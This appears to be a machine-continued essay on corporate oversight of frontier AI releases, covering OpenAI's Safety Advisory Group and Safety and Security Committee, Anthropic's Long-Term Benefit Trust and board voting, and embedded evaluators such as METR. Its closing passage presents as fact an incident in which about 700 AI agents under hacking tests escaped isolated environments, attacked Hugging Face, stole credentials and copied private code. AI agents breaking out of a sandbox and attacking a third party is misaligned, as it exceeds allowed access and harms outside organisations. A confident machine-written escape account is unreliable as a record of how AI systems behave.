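OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises leadership, which makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, staff report on what a model can do in a few tracked areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model reaches the level the framework calls High, they also report on its safeguards. The SAG reviews these reports and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

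On paper this makes the SAG much weaker than Anthropic's RSO, because the chief executive can go ahead against its advice. But a group can include people who had no part in building the model, and when one member leaves, the others still know about past decisions. A chief executive who rejects a written recommendation also creates a record that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could later ask to see. Leadership appoints the group's members, though, so a member who objects too often could lose their seat.

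Other large developers leave the decision to executives who already have other jobs. In Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. The recommendation has to include an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under Meta's framework, published the same month, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

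Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, requires testers who find that a model exceeds a critical threshold to tell the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president has an obvious interest in releasing the model, but informing the others makes it harder for that executive to hide the result. Senior leadership then decides what to do. In August 2025, xAI instead planned to name a "risk owner" for each area, such as cyberattacks. This makes clear who is accountable, but not whether that person has the power to stop anything. These companies may have changed the details since.

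| Overseer | Who appoints the overseer | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Not stated | The chief executive and the RSO together | The board, through its general powers; the board and the Trust must both approve when marginal risk plays a major role | None |
| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a designee | The board and the SSC | None |
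| Microsoft's executive officers for AI governance | Not stated | The officers or their delegates | The board, through its general oversight | None |

The budget column may be the most informative. If a policy doesn't state a budget, outsiders can't tell whether an officer has five testers or fifty, and the company can shrink the function without changing the policy.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

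In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began trying to get inside knowledge and independence from the same people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

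Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has started talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work with less access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of one part of the February Risk Report, the second in anticipation of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of what the reviewers saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers had much more information than the public, but much less than an employee could get by asking colleagues.

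The August Risk Report is the best illustration so far of what deeper access can add. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

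In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. The timing alone is poor evidence that the review influenced Anthropic, especially as Anthropic attributed its decision to what it expected from future models. Still, the public learned from an outsider about a doubt that the approved public report had played down.

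Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. The company can still require redactions. The first big assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

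That right makes the redactions much less harmful than secret ones would be, because readers know what kind of thing is missing. But they now have to take METR's word where they previously had to take Anthropic's. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. An outsider can hardly tell whether that reason is about safety or commercial advantage, since slowing down rivals could serve both.

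Some critics think the arrangement is close to worthless. A month before it began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't meaningfully independent, is understaffed and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because those supervisors have government backing.

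Gyges is right about authority. METR has access to information and a platform, but these are among the weakest oversight powers, and it can't delay a launch. The charge about independence is harder to settle. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point, which counts against the idea that friendship has made it useless. But the disagreement was fairly comfortable because both sides thought the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if the evaluators thought a model was dangerous and the company wanted to release it.

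A law could prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement whenever it liked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's present arrangement as voluntary. A legal requirement would help less if each company could still choose and pay its own evaluators, because an organisation that wanted to be chosen again would have a reason to please the company.

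OpenAI has spread the work across more organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations makes OpenAI less able to silence criticism by falling out with one of them. But there may be no organisation responsible for finding a problem that falls between two scopes, and a requested delay may hold back a warning until after the launch.

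## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and their limits

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors, so it can remove directors who ignore a warning about one of the company's models. An outside evaluator can only publish the warning. The trustees own no shares that would rise after a launch, and they choose their own successors. But they have other jobs and rely on the company for most of what they know about its models. They are roughly in the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has the authority to overrule a subordinate but often knows too little to use it.

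### Why Anthropic built a trust

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it wanted directors to have a real incentive to balance profit against the public interest at "key junctures", when a decision could affect people well beyond the company. The Trust was therefore meant for rare, important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the October 2026 prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

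Anthropic's outside lawyers gave the trustees their power through a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect directors but pays them nothing. The lawyers also had to decide who could sue a trustee. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who misbehaves, but this trust exists for a purpose, and its intended beneficiary is humanity. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. This is reasonable, since somebody has to be able to sue a trustee who takes bribes, but those who can sue include the people the trustees are supposed to check.

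The lawyers also phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them.

### Who votes on what

In its October prospectus, Anthropic set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
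|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

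The percentages for Class A and Class F apply only to general votes, which cover shareholder resolutions and the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders therefore can't use their 50.1% to pick a Class T director, and the Trust can't use Class T to pass a shareholder resolution.

The founders vote their share as a block, and any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the Trust should outlast the founders' control.

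Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together hold roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the 50.1%, but they haven't given it away yet. A founder who has given away most of their equity has less to gain from a rushed launch, which makes the arrangement better for safety than ordinary founder control.

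### Changing or ending the Trust

Anthropic expected to adjust the Trust as it learned from experience. In 2023 it wrote that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but under what it called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without their consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust's power grew.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, took this as a reason to doubt the whole design. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic hadn't published the details. If three large investors held enough votes to overrule or abolish it, the trustees would presumably avoid any decision those investors strongly opposed. Stein-Perlman concluded only that Anthropic hadn't publicly demonstrated that the Trust could do anything its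 stockholders disliked.

A defender can reply that the Trust's power still matters despite its limits, because investors who abolished an independent safety trust would have to do so openly, probably during a dispute about whether a model was dangerous. A paper described in Fortune (2026) goes further and argues that unconstrained guardians are themselves a danger. It argues that the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023 hurt both the investors and the mission, since Altman stayed and the safety-minded directors left. The paper argues that Anthropic's model is better because trustees can also make terrible decisions, and a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust.

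The 2026 documents answered some of Stein-Perlman's questions. The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board is now in force and has no end date. The prospectus also shows that outside investors are no longer the main threat to the Trust. Class A can never have more than 49.9% of general votes, so no majority or supermajority of those votes can form without the founders. If changing the Trust took 85% of general votes, for example, the founders would have 50.1% and would need about 70% of the public votes as well.

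The actual rule may count votes differently. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the forum writer loops reviewed the charter in force shortly before the filing and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, so loops concluded that any way to bypass the trustees must be in the unpublished trust agreement. An unpublished voting agreement might also restrict how the Trust chose directors. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, made a similar complaint about undisclosed terms.

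Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow provisions about the public benefit purpose. This helps a bit, but a public benefit purpose mostly permits directors to put safety first rather than requiring them to.

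### The founders, the employees and the nominating committee

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the employees would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees.

There are good reasons to give employees that role. They know the technology far better than public investors do, and some of them would have seen the worrying test results themselves. The co-founders can't hold Class E stock, so they can't vote twice. But most employees also draw a salary from the company, own shares in it and report to a boss, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees revolted in support of the chief executive the board had fired. Anthropic's employees might well do the same, especially if the trustees couldn't explain their reasons in public without revealing dangerous details.

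One proposal from outside the company is for Dario Amodei to tell staff now that he wouldn't manoeuvre against the board or the Trust if they tried to remove him, and that staff shouldn't help anyone undermine them. Nobody could enforce this promise, but it would make a revolt harder to organise because Amodei would first have to break his word.

The founders may also have influence earlier, when the board considers candidates. A nominating committee normally vets potential directors, and KSL reports that Anthropic's includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq usually expects a committee of independent directors but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust controls the board. The Trust's control is supposed to make the board independent of management, but it also allows an executive to sit on the nominating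 committee.

How much this matters depends on the committee's power over a candidate the trustees have already chosen. If it could refuse only someone with a legal disqualification or a job at a rival, it would mostly protect the company against careless choices. If it could refuse a candidate for poor judgement and put the question to employees, management could use it to keep out the person the trustees wanted on the board in a dispute with management.

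### Trying to stop one release

If the trustees conclude from test results, days before a launch, that a model isn't safe, they can't order the company to wait. They can ask the directors they elected to raise it at a board meeting, but those directors owe their duties to the corporation and have to use their own judgement. A Class T director who thinks the trustees have misread the results should vote for the launch.

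The board decides by majority. In early October 2026, loops listed three directors whom the Trust had elected (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and one empty Trust seat. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, and wanting to launch wouldn't normally count as a conflict.

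The table assumes that the tie-break survived the share offering and that all three directors from outside the Trust favour the launch:

| Situation | To stop | To launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board, all four Trust directors object | 4 | 3 | Stopped |
| Full board, one Trust director favours the launch | 3 | 4 | Launched |
| One Trust seat empty, the other three object | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
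| One Trust seat empty, one Trust director favours the launch | 2 | 4 | Launched |

When the board is full, the Trust's directors can stop a release only if they are unanimous or persuade another director to join them. A vacant seat helps the chief executive almost as much as an extra vote would.

Some illustrative numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose each Trust director has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees, the outside director whom the Trust didn't elect has a 20% chance, and both Amodeis will vote to launch. If the votes are independent, a full board stops the release with probability

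0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 49%

where the second term covers the cases in which the outside director makes up for one Trust director. With one Trust seat empty, all three remaining Trust directors and the outside director have to agree, so the probability is

0.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 10%

Directors talk to each other before they vote, so it is a poor assumption that their votes are independent. But even if the Trust's directors always voted together, the empty seat would still cut the probability from 80% to 16%.

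If the board is full and one Trust director won't object, the trustees can remove that director, but removal alone doesn't win the vote. It turns a 3–4 loss into a 3–3 tie, which the chief executive breaks. If another Trust seat was already empty, removal turns a 2–4 loss into a 2–3 loss. The trustees win only once the replacement has joined, read enough to form a view and voted.

Each of these steps takes time. If the trustees decide by majority, three of the four now serving have to agree to the removal. Then they need a candidate who is free of conflicts and willing to join a public dispute at short notice. Even without an emergency, the trustees hadn't filled their empty board seat after more than four months. They could save a lot of time by agreeing on a reserve candidate in advance.

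A faster option, which each trustee can use only once, is to resign in public. This has no legal effect on the release, but a listed company would struggle to explain why a former chair of the Federal Reserve had left its safety trust in protest. Famous trustees can make this threat more credibly than unknown experts, which is one argument for appointing them.

Directors would have to weigh the delay against the company's large financial commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended prospectus in early November showed $17.0 billion of revenue for the third quarter and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. At the third quarter's rate, those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Three weeks without a new model wouldn't bankrupt the company, but a board with those commitments will want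 strong evidence before it votes for repeated delays.

### What the Trust can approve itself

Anthropic's scaling policy gives the trustees some powers they can use without going through the directors. They receive regular safety briefings, can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and approve the external reviewers. Without that approval, a reviewer who hoped to work for Anthropic again would have to please only Anthropic.

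The Trust's strongest direct power is over reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with competitors' models. These reports need the Trust's approval as well as the board's, so the Trust can veto them where commercial pressure is likely to be worst. This veto is the closest thing to support for the claim in Bilanz that the Trust can block important decisions.

Management can often avoid the veto, however, by relying on a different argument. Staff who write a Risk Report know that a comparison with competitors will trigger a vote by the trustees, while a claim that the safeguards work well enough won't. Avoiding the vote does no harm if the safeguards do work, but the trustees need to be able to tell when that claim is weak. An external review would help them do so.

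The board can also amend the scaling policy without the Trust's consent. If all the Trust's seats were filled, its directors could block an amendment that removed the trustees' veto. With one seat empty and the old tie-break in force, the other three directors could pass it. Doing so would badly damage their reputations, so it is unlikely in an ordinary dispute.

The timing of the trustees' information has also become a weakness. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the trustees received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. A launch can now fall between two Risk Reports, so the trustees may learn about it from a briefing or from the news.

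Anthropic's charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. As examples, loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Advance notice would let trustees prepare for a sale of the company, but there is no sign that the requirement covers an ordinary product launch.

### How the Trust has used its powers

The Trust has been slow to fill seats on the board. Its first director, Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024 and Hastings a year later. Liddell followed in February 2026, though the announcement didn't mention who had elected him and loops worked it out by elimination. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, directors elected by the Trust became a majority for the first time. Kreps resigned on 22 May, ending the majority after 38 days. In early October, the Trust's directors still held only three of the six occupied seats.

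The trustees are responsible for how long the seat stayed empty, though it would be unfair to blame them for the resignation itself, which loops presumes was due to a conflict of interest. The vacancy lasted through the months before a share offering, when the board was making unusually important decisions. The trustees may have been looking for an excellent director, or have thought the existing board was doing fine. But trustees who expected to need their majority would probably have tried to fill the seat sooner.

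Two of the Trust's own five seats were vacant for more than a year. The first trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano. Stein-Perlman records that Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute. The next trustee, Richard Fontaine, didn't join until June 2025. Shah is the only one of the first five still serving.

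The trust had four trustees at the end of October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October and filled one of two vacancies (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

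Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four trustees specializes in it. Christiano, a former trustee, did, and the Trust hasn't replaced him with another specialist. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems right.

The current trustees have useful experience. Bernanke has supervised banks that knew much more about their own risks than he did, and Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. People with this experience can spot an evasive answer, but they are less likely to notice a missing test in a long report on whether a model can deceive its developers, unless someone working for them points it out.

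### The trustee who became an executive

The remaining vacancy dates from August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had become a trustee earlier that year, left the Trust to join Anthropic's management as its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. When Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust, it mentioned that he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models.

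There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, and the company had obvious reasons to want him. But his hiring might make other trustees less willing to challenge the company. Trustees have no shares, so a well-paid executive job could be the largest reward the company can offer them, and a trustee who made trouble would be unlikely to get one. Landier and colleagues' risk managers lose their influence in the same way when traders can offer them attractive jobs.

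US law partly addresses this problem in auditing by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. If former trustees had to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic, the reward would be more distant and less certain. The Trust might lose some candidates who want the option of working there later, but those are arguably the candidates whose independence it should worry about.

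### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both, and neither is a founder or employee of Anthropic. This makes the committee much more independent than the nominating committee.

Narasimhan's experience as chief executive of Novartis is relevant. A drug company has to test a product, submit the results and wait for a regulator's approval before selling it, so he knows how much a delay costs and why it can be worth the money. But running Novartis is a full-time job, and a two-person committee has only one member left when the other is travelling. Neither member has a background in AI safety research.

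The committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, also vote on the board. If both thought a release was unsafe, they would have half of the four votes needed to stop it. Hastings and the holder of the fourth Trust seat would probably give their view a lot of weight, since they had studied the evidence. That deference could also work against the trustees. If both committee members were satisfied with a release, only two Trust directors would be left to oppose it, and the trustees would have to persuade two of the three directors from outside the Trust or replace the committee's members.

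### Staff, money and the Oversight Board's trust

Much less is known about the Trust's resources than about its powers. The trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, so how much they can find out for themselves depends heavily on whether they have staff. Their fees are a smaller issue, since a fixed fee gives a trustee no reason to favour a launch, though one who needed the income might be reluctant to annoy the colleagues who vote on their next term.

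Some outsiders have proposed that the Trust employ its own technical expert, who would hold no Anthropic equity and whom the company couldn't fire. This is a very good idea. The expert could read the unredacted Risk Reports, talk to the researchers and tell the trustees which of the company's arguments are weak. A few good staff might help the Trust the way better resources helped the poorly informed outsider in the earlier worked example, and they would cost very little by Anthropic's standards.

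Meta did more to secure the budget of its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that pays the board's members and employs its staff. Meta can't take back the money it has already paid in, even if the board makes an embarrassing ruling.

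A tenth of that first payment, $13 million, would pay for 26 researchers for a year at $500,000 each. Anthropic recently put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, but Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the Trust and is for donations and help for people harmed by AI. An endowment for the trustees should probably be in cash, because a trust funded by Anthropic's shares would lose money whenever it delayed a successful product.

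The Oversight Board also shows that a secure budget can do little without authority. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta announced sweeping changes to its moderation rules, and the board later criticised the company for making them hastily and outside its normal procedure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is in nearly the opposite position. It can replace the directors who approve a policy but may have nobody of its own to check whether the policy works. Giving the Trust a similar budget would be much easier than letting the Oversight Board choose most of Meta's directors. The trustees would still need Anthropic's cooperation to test unreleased models, because only Anthropic can provide access to them.

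## Parent companies and safety oversight at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's directors but can't order it to hold back a model. A committee on a parent company's board can have both powers, because the parent controls the developer and can require the committee's approval for every release. But the parent usually owns a large part of the business, so its directors have their own reasons to want a model released. OpenAI's parent is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and Google DeepMind's is Alphabet, an ordinary listed company.

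### How the Foundation kept control of OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders originally planned for the charity to give up control of the commercial business in return for equity, and to spend the money on separate charitable projects (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the charity's chairman announced that it would keep control. The two attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

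OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation now holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, and the power to remove them. It needs this stock because it owned only 26% of the company's equity when the deal closed. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's share at about 27% and that of employees and other investors at 47%. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, says that oversight by a nonprofit with a minority stake is unusual.

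The OpenAI Foundation's board could give up its Class N stock. It would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that removed its right to appoint directors. That would give the attorney general enough time to object, but very little time to study a company this size.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can order

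The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, describes the committee's powers, and Delaware secured very similar commitments.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require more safeguards or halt a model's release even if the model has passed every threshold in the company's safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group has recommended release, and Sam Altman has approved it. The committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. This is valuable because a company's thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to include, and the committee can act on a test result that worries its members for some other reason.

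Under the memorandum, the SSC is also to have "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the company and the Foundation. That sounds broader than a power over releases, but Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition of critics that had opposed the original plan, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Restarting a training run after an accident presumably counts, but it's unclear whether a contract with the Pentagon would.

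On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance those interests against its mission.

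The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a director who wants to launch can nearly always find a reason connected to the mission. They can argue that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival will take the lead if OpenAI waits, and some will sincerely believe it. The rule probably helps most when a director leaves evidence of the wrong motive, such as an email about the share price. Even so, it changes what people can comfortably argue in a meeting, and it protects a director who votes for a delay from complaints that they neglected the investors.

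### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The SSC got these powers in stages. When it formed in May 2024, four directors, including Altman, led it. Five OpenAI employees also sat on it: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. The committee was well informed, but several members were judging their own work.

| Date | Chair | Altman a member? | Main power |
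|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board | Yes | Recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter | No | Delaying a release until the company deals with safety concerns |
| October 2025 | Zico Kolter | No | Requiring safeguards, up to halting a release, and approving safety-related actions |

In the second stage, the committee's members were Kolter; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and its members would talk regularly with the safety and security teams. Removing employees from the committee made it more independent but also more reliant on briefings, the trade-off described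 in the earlier comparison of insiders and outsiders.

The 2025 agreements may have changed less than they seem to. Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). However, they added an outside party, California's attorney general. OpenAI could previously have weakened the committee with a board vote, but the Foundation must now notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A safety officer whose powers exist only in a company policy lacks these protections.

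### Nine directors on both boards

By the autumn of 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Most of the people who are supposed to hold the company to its charitable mission therefore also run its commercial affairs. Altman is one of the nine, so he sits on the board that can remove him as a director of the company.

OpenAI says its two boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit. Two separate boards could spend months arguing about who decides what, and directors who know the business are harder to mislead. If Adams and Ferreira are right about strict boards, management would also tell a separate Foundation board very little.

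Directors who sit on both boards can't easily stop caring about the company's growth when they move from one board's meeting to the other's. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum's remedy is annual training for the directors on their duties to each board. Outside lawyers provide it together with the commercial company's chief compliance officer, who works for the company the directors are overseeing.

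Some directors also have outside business interests that involve OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, lists several. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares, and Taylor runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's case matters most here because he was still a member of the SSC in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. The value of a stake in a supplier doesn't rise and fall with each model release, so this is a much weaker conflict than owning OpenAI shares. But Anthropic doesn't let its external reviewers have a financial interest in the company, and it seems odd to expect less of a director who can halt a launch.

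The Foundation also has a conflict of interest as an institution. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It plans to give away at least $1 billion in a year, so a half-percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it as much as that year's grants. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI describes this as aligning incentives, and no director keeps the money. But even a director with entirely charitable motives, such as curing diseases, could find it painful to vote for a delay that wipes out several years of medical grants.

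### Kolter and Christiano as observers

Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board because the attorneys general made it a condition. A director of the commercial company would help approve the budget and sales targets and then have to judge launches on which those targets depended, whereas Kolter has no vote on the budget or targets. To keep him informed, the memorandum lets him observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety and security.

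The agreement required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. Paul Christiano filled that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and also joined the SSC. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

Like Kolter, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can hear management's case for a launch directly, ask questions early and notice when the commercial discussion doesn't match what the SSC has heard. He has a vote on the SSC, and on the Foundation's board when it chooses or removes the company's directors. The memorandum spells out the rights to information of the chair, Kolter, but not those of the second director, so Christiano's access as an observer seems to rest on OpenAI's own arrangements.

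Christiano is likely to be an outspoken member. On joining, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation states that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his advice on the subject he knows best.

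If the committee's earlier members have all stayed, it now has five members, of whom three also direct the commercial company. Suppose Kolter and Christiano want to halt a release and a majority decides. They need one more vote. If each of the other three has a 30% chance of agreeing and they make up their minds separately, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the three always vote together, it is only 30%. Either way, Anthropic's trustees face a harder task, since they need all four of their directors to object or must win over someone from outside.

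The larger weakness is that attending board meetings won't reveal a problem to an observer if management hasn't told the directors about it.

### What the committee has done with its powers

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question under oath the following year, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back.

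This is some of the best public evidence that an oversight body at an AI company has affected a launch. The requests for data also fit Aghion and Tirole's footnote about withholding approval until there is proof.

This is still weak evidence, because the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked for a few days when a short delay didn't matter. Blocking the release of a finished model for three months while a rival was taking customers would be a much better test, but there is no public sign that this has happened.

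The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exposed a different limit. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when a large group of AI agents escaped from their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain lists the decisions that came before the attack:

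- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, after patching it, OpenAI resumed the tests.

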